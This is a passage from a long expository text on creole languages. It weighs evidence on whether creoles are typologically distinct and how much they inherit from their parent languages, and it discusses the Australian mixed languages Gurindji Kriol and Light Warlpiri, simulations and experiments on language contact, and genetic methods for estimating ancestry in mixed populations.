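If creoles went through a similar break, they might share a structure that sets them apart from other languages. Bakker, Daval-Markussen and colleagues tested this in *Creoles are typologically distinct from non-creoles* (2011), using larger samples than earlier researchers had. One of their datasets covered 188 languages, including 34 pidgins and creoles, and recorded which of 43 features, such as grammatical gender, each language had. Another recorded 97 features of creoles with seven different lexifiers, including Arabic and Assamese. The team analysed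 the data with multiple regression and with software that biologists had written to draw evolutionary trees and networks.

The network software measures the distance between two languages as the share of features on which they differ. DeGraff, Bass and Berwick (2012), in *Phylogenetic magic in Creolistics*, illustrate this with a toy example in which each language has a code of eight ones and zeros. French is 10101011, Haitian 10101001 and German 01010101. French and Haitian differ in one place out of eight, a distance of 0.125, while German and Haitian differ in six, a distance of 0.75. The software calculates the distance for every pair and draws similar languages close together. When Bakker and colleagues ran their real data, the pidgins and creoles formed their own cluster, and the researchers called the conclusion that creoles are structurally distinct "inescapable and robust".

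Michel DeGraff, a Haitian linguist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known opponent of what he calls Creole Exceptionalism, the belief that creoles are a special class of languages because of their origin or structure. He sees this belief as a legacy of colonial scholars who ranked creoles below "real" languages. But his objections to the 2011 study are mostly about its data.

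- Nearly 22 per cent of the values were missing (1,743 out of 8,084), and unevenly so. For two features, every pidgin and creole had a value, but about 74 per cent of the other languages did not. Gaps like these can create or widen a split between the groups.
- Some features depended on others. A language cannot mark the direct object twice if it does not mark it at all, yet seven languages had exactly this combination. In all, 152 of the 188 languages had at least one such contradiction.
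- Some values were plainly wrong. The dataset gave English, French and German no case marking on pronouns, although English distinguishes *I* from *me*.
- The sample might be biased in a way that its variety hides. If someone compares 15-year-old boys with other males and happens to choose only young basketball stars, the boys will seem unusually tall, even if they vary in nationality and hair colour.

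These errors make the 2011 network weak evidence by itself. They do not show that creoles resemble other languages, because better data could produce the same cluster. Bakker, the lead researcher, replied in *Feature pools show that creoles are distinct languages* (2017) that later studies had found the same cluster with better data. Those studies used between four and 130 features, mostly from lists that other linguists had compiled, and some included creoles with non-European lexifiers. He acknowledged one successful challenge, in which Harald Hammarström found a set of 12 features that did not separate 12 creoles from 12 other languages.

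DeGraff also offered positive evidence that Haitian descends from French. Linguists normally establish that languages are related by comparing their words and sounds, so he and his colleagues compared Haitian with French. The numbers, kinship terms, body parts, pronouns and prepositions correspond, and so do many details that could hardly match by chance. A Haitian says *de zan* for "two years" and *twa zan* for "three years", with the same linking *z* sound as in French *deux ans* and *trois ans*. The ordinal ending *-yèm*, as in *twazyèm* ("third"), comes from French *-ième* and keeps some of its irregularities.

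This is strong evidence that speakers passed on more than a list of words, since the linking sounds and the ending are parts of a system. It does not refute Thomason, who accepts that the vocabulary is French but disputes the origin of the rest. DeGraff and colleagues also trace grammatical markers to French. For example, they derive *te*, which marks past time, from *était* ("was"). Critics reply that some of these markers were ordinary words in French, and that speakers of Haitian gave them new grammatical functions.

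### Testing the creole profile against ancestry

If creoles form a cluster, it may be because their parents are similar. Most of the well-studied ones combine a Western European lexifier with West African substrates. *Grammars are robustly transmitted even during the emergence of creole languages* (Blasi, Michaelis and Haspelmath 2017) therefore separates two claims: that creoles share features that distinguish them from other languages, and that they did not get these features from their parents. The first is true of most language families, and only the second would suggest a break from the parent languages.

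The researchers compared 48 creoles with 111 other languages chosen to represent the world's linguistic diversity. They used 41 features shared by two large databases, mostly about word order, noun phrases, verb phrases and clauses. Since the exact parents of a creole are often unknown, they classed lexifiers broadly as Germanic, Romance or other, and substrates as Austronesian, from the "Macro-Sudan belt" (a zone across Africa where unrelated languages share many grammatical features), or other.

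They then tested whether each feature varied with these groups. One example is the order of possessor and possession. French speakers put the possessor last (*la maison de Jean*, "the house of Jean"), while English speakers can put it first (*John's house*) or last (*the roof of the house*). The creoles divide as follows.

| Usual order in the creole | Germanic lexifier | Romance lexifier | Other lexifier |
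|---|---|---|---|
| Possessor first | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Possessor last | 3 | 19 | 5 |
| Both, with neither dominant | 8 | 1 | 0 |

These counts cover 53 creoles, five more than the main comparison. Someone who did not know a creole's lexifier would do best to always guess "possessor last", which would be right for 27 of the 53, or 51 per cent. Someone who knew it would guess "possessor first" for the Germanic group and "possessor last" for the others, and would be right for 13 + 19 + 5 = 37, or 70 per cent. In the main sample of 48, knowing the lexifier group raises the success rate from 46 to 67 per cent, while knowing the substrate group raises it only to 52. Even the eight creoles with both orders fit the lexifier pattern, because Germanic languages also have both orders.

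Other features are more closely linked to the substrate. Speakers of many creoles emphasize a verb by saying it twice, roughly as in "it's work that he works". Without knowing either parent group, the best guess about whether a creole has this construction is right 57 per cent of the time. Knowing the lexifier group raises this to 66 per cent, and knowing the substrate group raises it to 82 per cent. In general, word order mostly followed the lexifier, while the substrate was most clearly linked to features of the verb, including the marking of tense and aspect. Some features varied with both.

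The figures make the evidence look stronger than it is, because many creoles are related to each other. Yakpo (2021), in *Creole Prosodic Systems Are Areal, Not Simple*, traces the English-lexifier creoles of West Africa and the Caribbean to one or a few ancestors in the seventeenth century. If ten later creoles inherited their possessor order from one early creole, they count as ten cases in the table, although speakers settled the order only once. The same problem affects the studies that found a creole cluster. Michaelis (2020), in *Avoiding bias in comparative creole studies*, pointed out that linguists still had no agreed standard for a representative sample of creoles, and proposed a new way to choose one.

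### Can a program still recognize a creole?

Blasi and colleagues next had a computer program sort the 159 languages into creoles and non-creoles. The program built 1,000 decision trees, each repeatedly dividing the languages by whichever feature best separated the two groups. They ran it first with all 41 features and then without those that showed a link to ancestry. Precision is the share of languages labelled creoles that are creoles, and recall is the share of creoles that the program found.

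| Features used | Precision | Recall | What this means in languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 41 | 0.96 | 0.92 | About 44 of 48 creoles found, and about 2 others labelled as creoles by mistake |
| Only those with no detected link to ancestry | 0.76 | 0.85 | 41 of 48 creoles found, and 13 others labelled as creoles by mistake |

To check that this was not luck, the researchers shuffled the labels "creole" and "non-creole" 500 times and repeated the analysis. The program then usually found no useful features and classified every language as a non-creole. This partly answers DeGraff and colleagues, who had argued that enough features can distinguish almost any arbitrary set of languages, because this program usually could not do that with these data. It could distinguish the actual creoles, so Bakker was right that a creole profile exists.

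In the second row, the program still found most creoles after the researchers had removed the features linked to ancestry. This seems to count against the ancestry explanation, but the researchers replied that their test could not detect every link. For example, like the Germanic and Romance languages, nearly all creoles have prepositions, as in "in the house", rather than words that follow the noun. Even if every creole inherited its prepositions from its lexifier, the creole groups would not differ, so the test could not detect the link. Similarly, a study of a town where everyone has brown eyes could not show that children inherit them. Most of the remaining features either were like this or varied too much within the parent groups to give a clear result.

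The program's mistakes give some support to this reply. The languages it wrongly labelled as creoles included English, Spanish and Yoruba, which are parents of creoles or close to them. The creoles it missed included Korlai and Sri Lanka Portuguese, which developed in South Asia and have neither African nor Austronesian substrates. But it also mistook Wari', from the Brazilian Amazon, and Maung, from northern Australia, for creoles, though neither was a parent of any creole in the sample. The fall in precision from 0.96 to 0.76 is not decisive either, because a program usually does worse with fewer features, whether or not those features are related to ancestry.

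Blasi and colleagues found no feature, among those they examined, that all creoles share and their parent languages generally lack. Such a feature would be the strongest evidence for a creole-specific process. Blasi and colleagues concluded that most creole grammar comes from the parent languages or from later contact, and that a pidgin stage is implausible because it would have wiped out the patterns that creoles carry on.

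The first conclusion is better supported than the second. The results are strong evidence against Bickerton's claim that children had to supply the basic grammar themselves. They are weaker evidence against McWhorter, who replied on Language Log that pidgins often have much substrate influence. Mikael Parkvall, another member of the 2011 team, added that speakers have to put words in some order. Even the most basic pidgin would therefore follow the order of a language its speakers already knew, so continuity in word order cannot rule out a pidgin stage.

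### What creole speakers lost

Parkvall thought it more revealing to look at features a language can do without, such as grammatical gender, special polite pronouns and verb endings that show how the speaker knows something. If creoles regularly lack these features, especially when both parents had them, ordinary inheritance does not explain their absence. He gave gender and noun classes as examples of features that almost never survive, even when the lexifier and the substrates both had them.

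He also warned that a feature shared by a creole and its parent language does not prove continuous inheritance. English has definite and indefinite articles, and so do most English-lexifier creoles, which a database would record as continuity. But the creole articles generally come from *that* and *one*, not from *the* and *a*. He concluded that speakers lost the English articles and later made new ones from other English words. If so, the creoles kept English vocabulary and have the same grammatical category as English, but there was a period when that category was missing.

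The contributor who had raised the question of French infinitives noted that several Romance languages kept their gender systems despite contact with Basque or Hungarian, neither of which has grammatical gender. Romance creoles, however, regularly lost gender. The lack of gender in West African substrates therefore cannot fully explain the loss, and creole formation must have differed in some way from contact in Europe. A pidgin stage could be the difference, but so could the large number of adult learners, since adults have much more trouble with gender than children do.

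Sandro Sessarego of the University of Texas at Austin addressed loss in a 2020 reply to Blasi and colleagues. According to UT Austin's *How Creole Languages Evolve May Depend on How People Began Using Them*, he explains creoles by how adults learn a second language without teaching. They borrow words from the unfamiliar language and impose grammar from the languages they already know. They also lose some material, especially word endings and tone, which he calls grammatical reduction. He argued that the 2017 study largely left out the kinds of features that learners lose, which would make survival look high.

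This is a fair criticism, and Blasi and colleagues had already acknowledged that their data covered word structure poorly. But Sessarego did not side with those who consider creoles simple. Speakers of Sranan, an English-lexifier creole of Suriname, kept distinctions of grammar, meaning and sound that English lacks and that come from the creole's other source languages.

Tone is a harder case than Sessarego's summary suggests. In a tone language, pitch helps to distinguish words. Yakpo describes Pichi, an English-lexifier creole on the island of Bioko in Equatorial Guinea, in which *gó* with a high tone means "go" and *gò* with a low tone marks the future. He found creole tone systems no simpler than those of other African languages. Creole speakers often turned English stress into tone, so Pichi *húmàn* ("woman") has a high tone where the English word has its stress. A single word can thus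 get its consonants and the position of its high tone from English but use pitch as African tone languages do.

Pichi looks like an exception to McWhorter's claim that young creoles do not use tone in this way. But Yakpo also found that the presence of tone varies by region. Creoles in Africa and isolated parts of Suriname have it, while most creoles elsewhere in the Americas have moved towards the stress systems of European languages. Guyanese Creole has both tone and stress. Contact with neighbouring languages can evidently add or remove tone over time, so modern Pichi's tone system does not prove that the earliest form of the language had one. The same difficulty arises wherever parent groups survive, because a creole may have taken a feature from a parent language at its founding or centuries later.

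### The dispute over complexity

McWhorter's claim that creoles are simple has kept the argument going. *A Uniformitarian Lens on Creole Languages* (Mufwene and Aboh, 2025) proposes the term "universal creolization". It argues that all languages mix to some degree through contact, so the division between creoles and non-creoles is false. Its main example is English, whose speakers borrowed a great deal from Norse and French.

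Thomason had answered this use of English in 2017. She put the share of loanwords in its basic vocabulary at only about 14 per cent. She also noted that its basic words and grammar come from the same West Germanic ancestor, whereas in her view those of Haitian do not share an ancestor. One can agree that all languages are mixed and still think that a large difference of degree deserves a name. Bakker defended a version of that view in a 2026 talk, *Neo-uniformitarianism and creole languages*. He accepted that the same linguistic processes operate in all periods, but argued that uncommon circumstances can lead to uncommon results. He objected to likening forced displacement and forced labour to the smooth passing on of a language in a stable society.

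Linguists also disagree about what "simple" means. They might count the parts of a word, the distinctions that speakers must make, or the irregular forms they must memorize, and a language can score high on one measure and low on another. Five sign-language researchers argued in *Deconstructing notions of morphological complexity* (2025) that scholars often judge the complexity of a whole language from a little evidence about word structure. They also criticized scholars for using a language's age to predict its complexity, and for extending claims about creoles to sign languages, which many scholars also regard as young. One of the five, Felicia Bisnath, presented the argument to a reading group at the University at Buffalo in March 2026 as part of a talk by Bisnath, Lutzenberger and colleagues.

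Jeff Good's *Paradigmatic complexity in pidgins and creoles* offers a narrower idea that may reconcile much of the evidence. Good derives his measures of complexity from a model of how creoles develop. He distinguishes sets of alternatives, such as all the forms of a verb or all the pronouns, from the way speakers string words together. A learner can pick up a word or a construction from a single example, but must hear every member of a set to master it, which takes far longer. People with little exposure to a language should therefore lose many of its sets while keeping much of its vocabulary and word order. This would explain why Blasi and colleagues, who looked largely at constructions and word order, saw continuity, and why Parkvall, who looked at optional distinctions, saw loss.

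Bakker's strongest remaining evidence comes from creoles with unusual parents. Yilan Creole in Taiwan has Japanese as its lexifier, and Nheengatu in the Amazon, which Bakker counts as a creole, has Tupinambá. Both fall within the creole cluster in his networks, while Japanese and Tupinambá do not. This is hard to explain if creoles resemble each other only because their lexifiers do. Parkvall added that Japanese and Atayal, the Taiwanese parent of Yilan Creole, both mark certain roles in the sentence that the creole leaves unmarked. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they show that the shared ancestry of the Atlantic creoles probably does not fully explain why creoles resemble each other.

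### Different parents in different parts

A table of continuity therefore needs several lines for language. Evidence shows that Haitian Creole clearly keeps French words and some French sound patterns, but lacks grammatical gender and most French verb endings. Much of its word order also continues French. Parts of its verb system have African counterparts too, although scholars still dispute individual markers.

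Even a single word can come from more than one parent language. In the Portuguese-lexifier creole of Guinea-Bissau, a close relative of Kriolu, *na* means "in". Portuguese has *na* ("in the"), and Igbo, Serer and Susu each have a word *na* with a similar use. Captives who heard the Portuguese word may have taken it for a word in their own language, which would have helped it survive. If speakers on both sides recognized the word, there is no point in asking which language it really continues.

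A language can also have different ancestors from its speakers. Haitians inherited most of their words from the French, but most of their ancestors were African. The founder principle offers one explanation for this difference. Evidence that Haitian Creole descends from French therefore does not show that Haitians continue the French as a people. The survival of African verb patterns also does not mean that Fongbe survived in Haiti, since a Fongbe speaker from Benin and a Haitian Creole speaker cannot understand each other.

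Resemblance among creoles is also weak evidence that they broke from their parent languages. Creoles may share a feature because their parents had it, because one creole descends from another, or because adult learners everywhere drop the same kinds of distinction. Only the last explanation involves a loss, and learners may drop the verb endings while keeping the word order. To show that part of a creole is new, a linguist needs to know what the parent languages had and find that none of them could have supplied it.

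## Languages observed, simulated and tested as they form

Nobody recorded the first speakers of Haitian Creole, so linguists have to infer how it began from the way people speak it now. In two Aboriginal communities in northern Australia, linguists arrived early enough to record the first generation to speak a new language, along with their parents and grandparents. The two new languages are mixed languages made by bilinguals, not creoles. To study how plantation creoles formed, researchers have turned to computer simulations and laboratory experiments.

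### Two new languages in northern Australia

From 1855, colonists looking for cattle pasture seized the land of the Gurindji and their neighbours in the Victoria River District. They killed many of the inhabitants and put the survivors to work on cattle stations in slave-like conditions. The stations also brought in a pidgin and later Kriol, an English-lexifier creole that Aboriginal people speak across much of northern Australia. By the 1970s, the linguist Patrick McConvell observed, the Gurindji mostly talked by switching back and forth between Gurindji and Kriol. This switching then settled into a language of its own, which linguists call Gurindji Kriol. Felicity Meakins of the University of Queensland has studied it since 2004. Wilmoth, Meakins and Algy (2025), in *Small language, big data*, describe the resulting collection of 178 hours of transcribed speech from 122 speakers, and give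 this example:

*Dat warlaku-ngku bin bait-im dat marluka fut-ta.* ("The dog bit the old man on the foot.")

The words for "dog" (*warlaku*) and "old man" (*marluka*) are Gurindji, and so are the endings *-ngku*, which marks the dog as the one that bites, and *-ta*, which means "on". The verb *bait-im* and the past marker *bin* (from English "been") are Kriol. In *fut-ta*, a Kriol noun has a Gurindji ending. Speakers also keep two sound systems apart. Words from Gurindji have three vowels and words from Kriol have five, according to *Gurindji Kriol*, Meakins's survey for the Atlas of Pidgin and Creole Language Structures (APiCS).

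The second language, Light Warlpiri, is spoken in Lajamanu, a town of about 700 people in the Tanami Desert. Carmel O'Shannessy went there in 1998 to support the teachers in a bilingual school and noticed how the children talked. She recorded about 90 hours of speech between 2001 and 2004. The University of Michigan's *A Scientist's Language* reports about 300 speakers.

| Part of the language | Gurindji Kriol | Light Warlpiri |
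|---|---|---|
| Noun endings | Mostly Gurindji | Mostly Warlpiri |
| Verbs | Kriol and Gurindji | Mostly English and Kriol |
| Tense markers | Kriol | A new system built from English and Kriol forms |
| Word order | Mostly subject, verb, object | The same, but freer than in English |
| Who speaks the older language | Mainly older people | Older people, and children as a second first language |

These young people are doing more than mixing languages as their elders do. O'Shannessy (2005), in *Light Warlpiri*, shows this with an argument between two people about who owned the money a child was playing with. A man in his forties used *bin*, the ordinary Kriol past marker, to say that Jangala had given it to him. A woman in her twenties replied, *a-m gib-im fibe dollar Nungarrayi-k* ("I gave five dollars to Nungarrayi"). In *a-m*, *a* means "I" and *-m* means that the event is not in the future,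 so the same form serves for present and past. For the future she would say *a-rra*. Neither Warlpiri nor English nor Kriol divides time this way, so speakers cannot be borrowing the system from them. O'Shannessy never heard older people use it, even when they mixed languages heavily.

*What younger speakers have to teach us* describes how the new language formed in two stages. Adults mixed Warlpiri with English and Kriol in a kind of baby talk to small children. The children of the 1970s and 1980s took this mixture for a single language, added to it, and grew up to pass it on. O'Shannessy (2021), in *How ordinary child language acquisition processes can lead to the unusual outcome*, compared the new verb forms with the mistakes of children learning only English, and found that both groups had reanalysed what they heard in the same ways. Children in an English-speaking town usually drop these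 reanalyses as they learn the adult forms, but at Lajamanu enough children shared them for them to become the norm. This is some evidence against the idea that a new language needs a special faculty like Bickerton's bioprogram, at least when the children hear plenty of speech. It is weaker evidence about plantation children, who may have heard much less.

Gurindji Kriol has new structures too. To say "he will lay him down in the yard", speakers combine *put-im*, from Kriol "put", with *makin*, Gurindji for "lie down". Kriol has only a few constructions of this kind and Gurindji has none.

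### A new language without a new people

Speakers of either mixed language can say that it continues the older one. In Kalkaringi, the main Gurindji community, people of all ages usually call the mixed language "Gurindji" when they talk to outsiders, and if they need to distinguish the older language they call it "hard" or "proper" Gurindji. Older people often describe the new way of talking as a loss, while younger people stress how much Gurindji is in it. At Lajamanu, adults and children consider Light Warlpiri a kind of Warlpiri. Meakins told the Australian broadcaster SBS, in *Excitement over 'new' Indigenous language*, that one could consider such languages either new or a continuation of the traditional ones.

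The Gurindji have the same name, land and forebears as before, and nobody seems to think they have become a different people. They are also still the same people by Barth's test. Cabo Verdeans acquired a new language and a new ethnic boundary together, but a group can evidently acquire the first without the second.

The older languages have fared differently in the two towns. Lajamanu's children also learn Warlpiri, and the linguist Nicholas Evans told SBS that the new language was an addition and not a replacement. This is less true at Kalkaringi, where Gurindji Kriol was the first language of every Gurindji person under 35 when Meakins surveyed it. *Intergenerational changes in Gurindji Kriol* compared stories told by 70 speakers and found that adults used much more Gurindji than children did. But recordings of the same community over several years showed most children using more Gurindji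 as they grew older, so data from a single year would have exaggerated the decline of Gurindji.

The mixed languages may not last either. ELDP's project record, *Documenting Gurindji Kriol, an Australian mixed language*, lists Gurindji Kriol as endangered because teenagers are moving towards Kriol. Light Warlpiri is under similar pressure from English.

Fieldwork of this kind is also easy to get wrong. Meakins's early studies found that speakers used the ending *-ngku* more often when the thing acting was inanimate. She had picked out the examples by hand, which makes it easy to miss cases where the ending is absent. When she and Wilmoth used a program to search a fully labelled collection, animacy no longer had a significant effect.

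### A model of plantation populations

Two towns are too few to show which conditions generally produce a new language. *Modeling the Emergence of Contact Languages* (Tria, Servedio and colleagues, 2015) uses an agent-based model, a program that simulates many individuals and their encounters, to study which conditions do so for plantation creoles. The model adapts the Naming Game, in which simulated people come to agree on a word for an object by keeping whichever word was last understood. In the adapted version, they keep or drop whole languages instead of words.

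The model has 10,000 people in three groups: Europeans, free people of colour (the census's "Mulattos"), and enslaved Africans. At the start, the first two groups speak the European language and the Africans speak "African", a single label for many languages. The program then repeats these steps.

1. It picks two people at random and makes one the speaker and the other the hearer. Europeans can only be speakers, so they never learn anything. If a European meets an enslaved African, the two talk only 6 per cent of the time.
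2. The speaker uses one of the languages he knows, chosen at random.
3. A hearer who does not know that language adds it to those he knows.
4. A hearer who does know it understands, and both people then drop every other language. The exception is "African", which two people who both speak it understand only 10 per cent of the time, because they probably come from different places.
5. A hearer who now knows both the European language and "African" has an 80 per cent chance of replacing everything he knows with a new language, the creole.

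Suppose that a free woman of colour speaks French to a man newly arrived from Africa. He adds French to his own language and will probably turn the two into creole. Another African who hears him adds creole to his own language, and the next time he hears it, he keeps only creole. Creole replaces "African" because two creole speakers always understand each other, while two "African" speakers usually do not. But each time a European speaks to a free person of colour, the European language may displace the creole. The more common language has more opportunities to spread, which helps explain why nearly everyone ends up speaking the same one.

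In the main simulations, either the European language or the creole always prevailed. An African language could prevail only if enough of the enslaved people shared it. The creole prevailed when the European share of the population fell below a sharp threshold, which varied with the share of non-Europeans who were free. Of the three probabilities, only the probability of Europeans and enslaved people talking to each other had much effect on the threshold. The more often they talked, the smaller the European share had to be for a creole to form.

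Tria and colleagues compared the model's line with census figures from the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries for US states and Caribbean territories. The line separated most of the places with creoles from those without. This is limited evidence for the model, because the census figures already fall into two clusters without it, and the researchers chose the probabilities that gave the best overall match. County figures for Georgia and South Carolina in 1790 provided a better test. Gullah, an English-lexifier creole, formed only along the coast, where some places had nine enslaved people for every white person. Inland, on the cotton plantations, enslaved people rarely made up more than 40 per cent of the population. The model put the Gullah counties on the creole side of the line without any new adjustment.

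The model uses a census from 1790, long after the first English-lexifier creoles had formed, if Yakpo is right to trace them to the seventeenth century. This late date fits awkwardly with the founder principle's emphasis on the earliest speakers, although Mufwene is one of the model's four authors. The census categories are also crude, and the model treats everyone enslaved as a newcomer from Africa, including people whose families had lived in Carolina for generations.

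The model also cannot help to decide between the rival theories of creole grammar, because its creole has no words or grammar and its fifth step assumes that contact can produce a creole. It represents slavery only as a low rate of conversation between Europeans and Africans, so it would produce the same result if the two groups had kept apart by mutual agreement.

### Contact between two groups of neural networks

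In *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019) let the languages develop inside the simulation. Their agents were neural networks, programs that adjust themselves through trial and error. Two agents each saw half of a picture of a coloured shape and exchanged messages made of ones and zeros. Each then chose one of ten captions, and the program rewarded them when both chose correctly. Groups of three or more settled on a shared code.

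The researchers trained two groups of agents separately, so that each had its own code, and then connected about a fifth of the possible pairs between the groups. Even agents with no direct contact with the other group learned to communicate with it. The researchers then kept one group at ten agents and varied the other from three to ten. To see what survived, they had copies of the agents from before contact play with agents from after it. This is a neat test of continuity, like checking whether a Fongbe speaker and a Haitian can understand each other.

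When the groups were clearly unequal, the larger group's old agents played almost perfectly with the new ones, while the smaller group's old agents did little better than chance, so the majority's code had replaced the minority's. When the groups were equal or nearly equal, old agents from both sides did clearly better than chance, so the final code was a blend. It was also simpler than either original, with fewer ways of expressing the same thing.

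Enslaved Africans greatly outnumbered Europeans in many plantation colonies, yet the creoles took most of their words from European languages, contrary to the rule that the majority wins. Tria and colleagues reproduced this by assuming that Europeans never learn new words and that Africans seldom share a language. Graesser and colleagues gave each group a single language of its own and both groups the same reward for cooperating, which is closer to two villages that trade than to a plantation.

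Their finding about simplicity can be compared with evidence from a language that linguists recorded as it formed. In *Birth of a contact language did not favor simplification*, Meakins, Hua and colleagues (2019) tracked 120 features of vocabulary and grammar in 78 Gurindji people from three generations. They adapted a model from population genetics to estimate how much change to expect if each generation copied its elders at random. Compared with that baseline, speakers favoured Kriol forms and new forms, but not simple ones. They were more likely to adopt a complex Kriol form than a simpler Gurindji one.

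This shows that mixture alone need not simplify a language, but not that creoles keep their parents' complexity. Gurindji speakers were fluent in both languages, whereas many plantation workers had little exposure to the lexifier, and Good attributes the loss of features such as verb endings to that poor exposure. "Simpler" also means something different in each study, since having fewer ways to send a message is not the same as having fewer verb endings.

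### Passing a mixture down the generations

Another kind of model follows a chain of teachers and pupils rather than a whole population. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, calls this process iterated learning, in which people learn a behaviour by observing others who learned it the same way. Each learner hears only a sample of the language and must guess the rest. An irregular expression survives only if the learner hears it, while a regular pattern can be reconstructed from a few examples. Over many generations, simulated languages that began as random pairings of signals and meanings became regular.

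In *Modeling language contact with the Iterated Learning Model*, Bullock and Houghton (2024) used such a chain to mix two languages, A and B. Both had a signal for each of 1,024 meanings, and meanings and signals were strings of ten ones and zeros. Each digit of a meaning determined one digit of its signal, somewhat as each part of a sentence's meaning has its own word. The first pupil saw 80 meanings, with signals drawn partly from A and partly from B. That pupil taught the next, and so on for twenty generations. The researchers varied A's share of the mixture from 50 to 100 per cent and ran each setting 50 times.

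| A's share of the first pupil's lessons | Usual result |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | A new language that matches neither A nor B |
| Slightly more | Sometimes A, sometimes B, sometimes neither |
| 75 per cent | A, almost every time |

The mixture was irregular at first but became regular again within about ten generations. If language A had a clearly larger share than language B, learners reconstructed A from the pieces and B disappeared. Here too the outcome changed abruptly, although the model has no population and no groups. The share can also stand for the authority with which adults present each language, so the model can represent power, though only as a number.

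Bullock and Houghton counted two languages as agreeing on a meaning only if all ten digits of the signal matched. A new language that took five digits of every signal from A and the other five from B would match A completely only when B's five digits happened to agree with A's, typically about once in 32 meanings. It would therefore score close to zero against both parents, so low scores do not show that an even mixture continues neither. Light Warlpiri might also score badly on such a test, since so many of its sentences combine Warlpiri noun endings with English or Kriol verbs. Bullock and Houghton acknowledge that they did not examine what the new languages were made of, though they think blends were rare.

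They also note that the model leaves out bilingual speakers and switching between languages, which is how both of the Australian languages began.

### An experiment with human learners

Researchers can also run chains of this kind with people. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* (Smith, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which Kenny Smith and Elizabeth Wonnacott taught adults a tiny invented language for describing moving pigs, cows, giraffes and rabbits. When there were two animals, either *fip* or *tay* followed the noun, with no rule about which. Each participant then described the same scenes, and the next person in the chain learned from those descriptions.

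Most participants reproduced the irregularity fairly faithfully, but after five people it had largely disappeared. In some chains one marker died out. More often both survived, but each noun took only one of them. These patterns grew from small accidents. If the first person happened to say *fip* a little more often with giraffes, the second noticed and exaggerated the tendency, and by the fifth it was a rule.

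A very similar change took place at Lajamanu. In the Warlpiri of the oldest speakers, the ending for "in" or "on" is *-ngka* after words of two syllables and *-rla* after longer ones. Speakers aged about 30 to 60 choose the ending by both the word's length and the language it comes from. In Light Warlpiri, *-ngka* usually goes with Warlpiri words and *-rla* with English or Kriol ones. As in the experiment, both endings survived, but speakers found a new rule for choosing between them. Counting the surviving Warlpiri endings would not reveal this change.

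The experiment cannot show how fast this happens in a real community, because each participant learned from only one person. Smith and colleagues point out that a child hears many people, whose accidental preferences may cancel out. Gurindji Kriol is consistent with this, since decades after it formed, its speakers still put the ending *-ngku* on only about two-thirds of the subjects that could take it. The participants also had no reason to care which marker prevailed, because none came from a language their families had spoken.

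### Loyalty to a language

People at Kalkaringi did have such reasons. Kriol spread through much of northern Australia in the same decades and became the dominant language in places such as Katherine and Timber Creek. People at Kalkaringi instead kept a large part of Gurindji within a new language.

Meakins connects this with politics. In 1966, Gurindji workers went on strike over their conditions, and the strike grew into a nine-year campaign for their land. The campaign led to the first successful land claim by an Aboriginal group in Australia and made the Gurindji famous. Kriol had come to stand for a broad northern Aboriginal identity, and keeping Gurindji words and endings was a way of remaining specifically Gurindji. McConvell suggests another cause, that Kalkaringi had only one traditional language, so people did not need Kriol to talk to their neighbours in town.

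Tria and colleagues' model could represent McConvell's explanation by raising the chance that two speakers of the older language understand each other, but it can't represent Meakins's. Light Warlpiri gives McConvell's explanation some support, because Lajamanu also had a single traditional language. O'Shannessy explains the mixing there mainly by how adults spoke to children, contact with Kriol speakers in Katherine and the pressure of English. But she too says the language expresses the identity of the town and its young people, and resistance to shifting completely to English. People may have been able to keep so much of the older language because they shared it, and wanted to out of loyalty.

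A modeller could add loyalty as one more probability, such as the chance that a person refuses to drop a language after a successful conversation in another. But if the modeller could adjust that number freely, the model could fit Kalkaringi and Katherine equally well without explaining either. The number would have to come from independent evidence, such as what people in the two towns said about their languages before the outcome was known.

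## Genetic studies of mixed populations

Genetic evidence bears mainly on descent, one of the seven respects in which a people may continue an earlier one, because people can stay loyal to a language, as the Gurindji did, but can't choose which DNA they inherit. Geneticists can estimate how much of a population's ancestry comes from each parent group, roughly when the groups mixed, and whether the men and women came from different groups. If they also record how the same people speak, they can check whether language and ancestry were passed down together.

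### How geneticists estimate ancestry

People commonly differ by a single chemical letter at many places in the genome, and a variant may be common in one parent group and rare in the other. Suppose a variant has a frequency of 80 per cent in group A, 20 per cent in group B and 62 per cent in a population descended from both. If a share *m* of the population's ancestry comes from A, then 0.8*m* + 0.2(1 − *m*) = 0.62, so *m* is 0.7. A single variant gives an unreliable estimate because its frequency can change by chance over the generations, so geneticists combine many thousands of variants.

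The same reasoning works for one person. The widely used program ADMIXTURE calculates the ancestry shares that would make a person's variants most probable. Researchers usually choose only the number of clusters, *K*, without entering where anyone comes from, and the program estimates each cluster's variant frequencies and each person's shares together. If *K* is 2 and the sample consists of Africans, Europeans and people descended from both, the two clusters normally match the two continents.

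An African share of 70 per cent measures genetic resemblance to the living Africans in the sample, who stand in for the captives of the fifteenth century. It does not show the route the ancestry took. If a Mandinka captive already had a distant European ancestor, DNA inherited from that ancestor would count as European.

### Dating a mixture from inherited segments

Everyone has two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, and the two copies exchange sections when the body makes eggs or sperm. The child of a Portuguese father and a Wolof mother has one wholly Portuguese copy and one wholly Wolof copy. That child passes on chromosomes in which long Portuguese and Wolof segments alternate, and exchanges in later generations shorten these segments. *Length Distribution of Ancestral Tracks under a General Admixture Model* (Ni, Yang and colleagues, 2016) calculates the segment lengths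 expected under different histories of mixture.

*Population genetics models of local ancestry* (2012) treats the cuts as random events, averaging one per generation in each morgan, a unit of genetic length. The longest human chromosome measures nearly three morgans. A cut ends an African segment only if the DNA on the other side is European. So if the African share is *m* and the groups mixed once, *g* generations ago, African segments should average about 1/((1 − *m*)*g*) morgans. With an African share of 71 per cent, that is 0.34 morgans after ten generations and 0.17 after twenty. Geneticists find the segments by comparing each stretch of a chromosome with reference samples, then solve for *g*.

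Cabo Verde is a good place to test such methods because its settlement date is known. *Sex-biased admixture and assortative mating shape genetic variation and influence demographic inference* (Korunes, Soares-Souza and colleagues, 2022) tested several on DNA from 563 islanders. The program ALDER, which measures how quickly the association between neighbouring variants fades with distance, dated the mixture to the middle or late 1700s, about three centuries too late.

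ALDER assumes that the groups mixed once and that people choose partners without regard to ancestry. But if people tend to have children with partners of similar ancestry, an African segment often exchanges sections with another African segment, and the cut leaves no trace. New arrivals also bring in long, uncut segments. A method that allowed for both gave dates closer to the settlement, but none of the date ranges reached it. Without a written record to correct them, genetic dates for the origin of a mixed people may well be too recent.

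### How much individuals should differ

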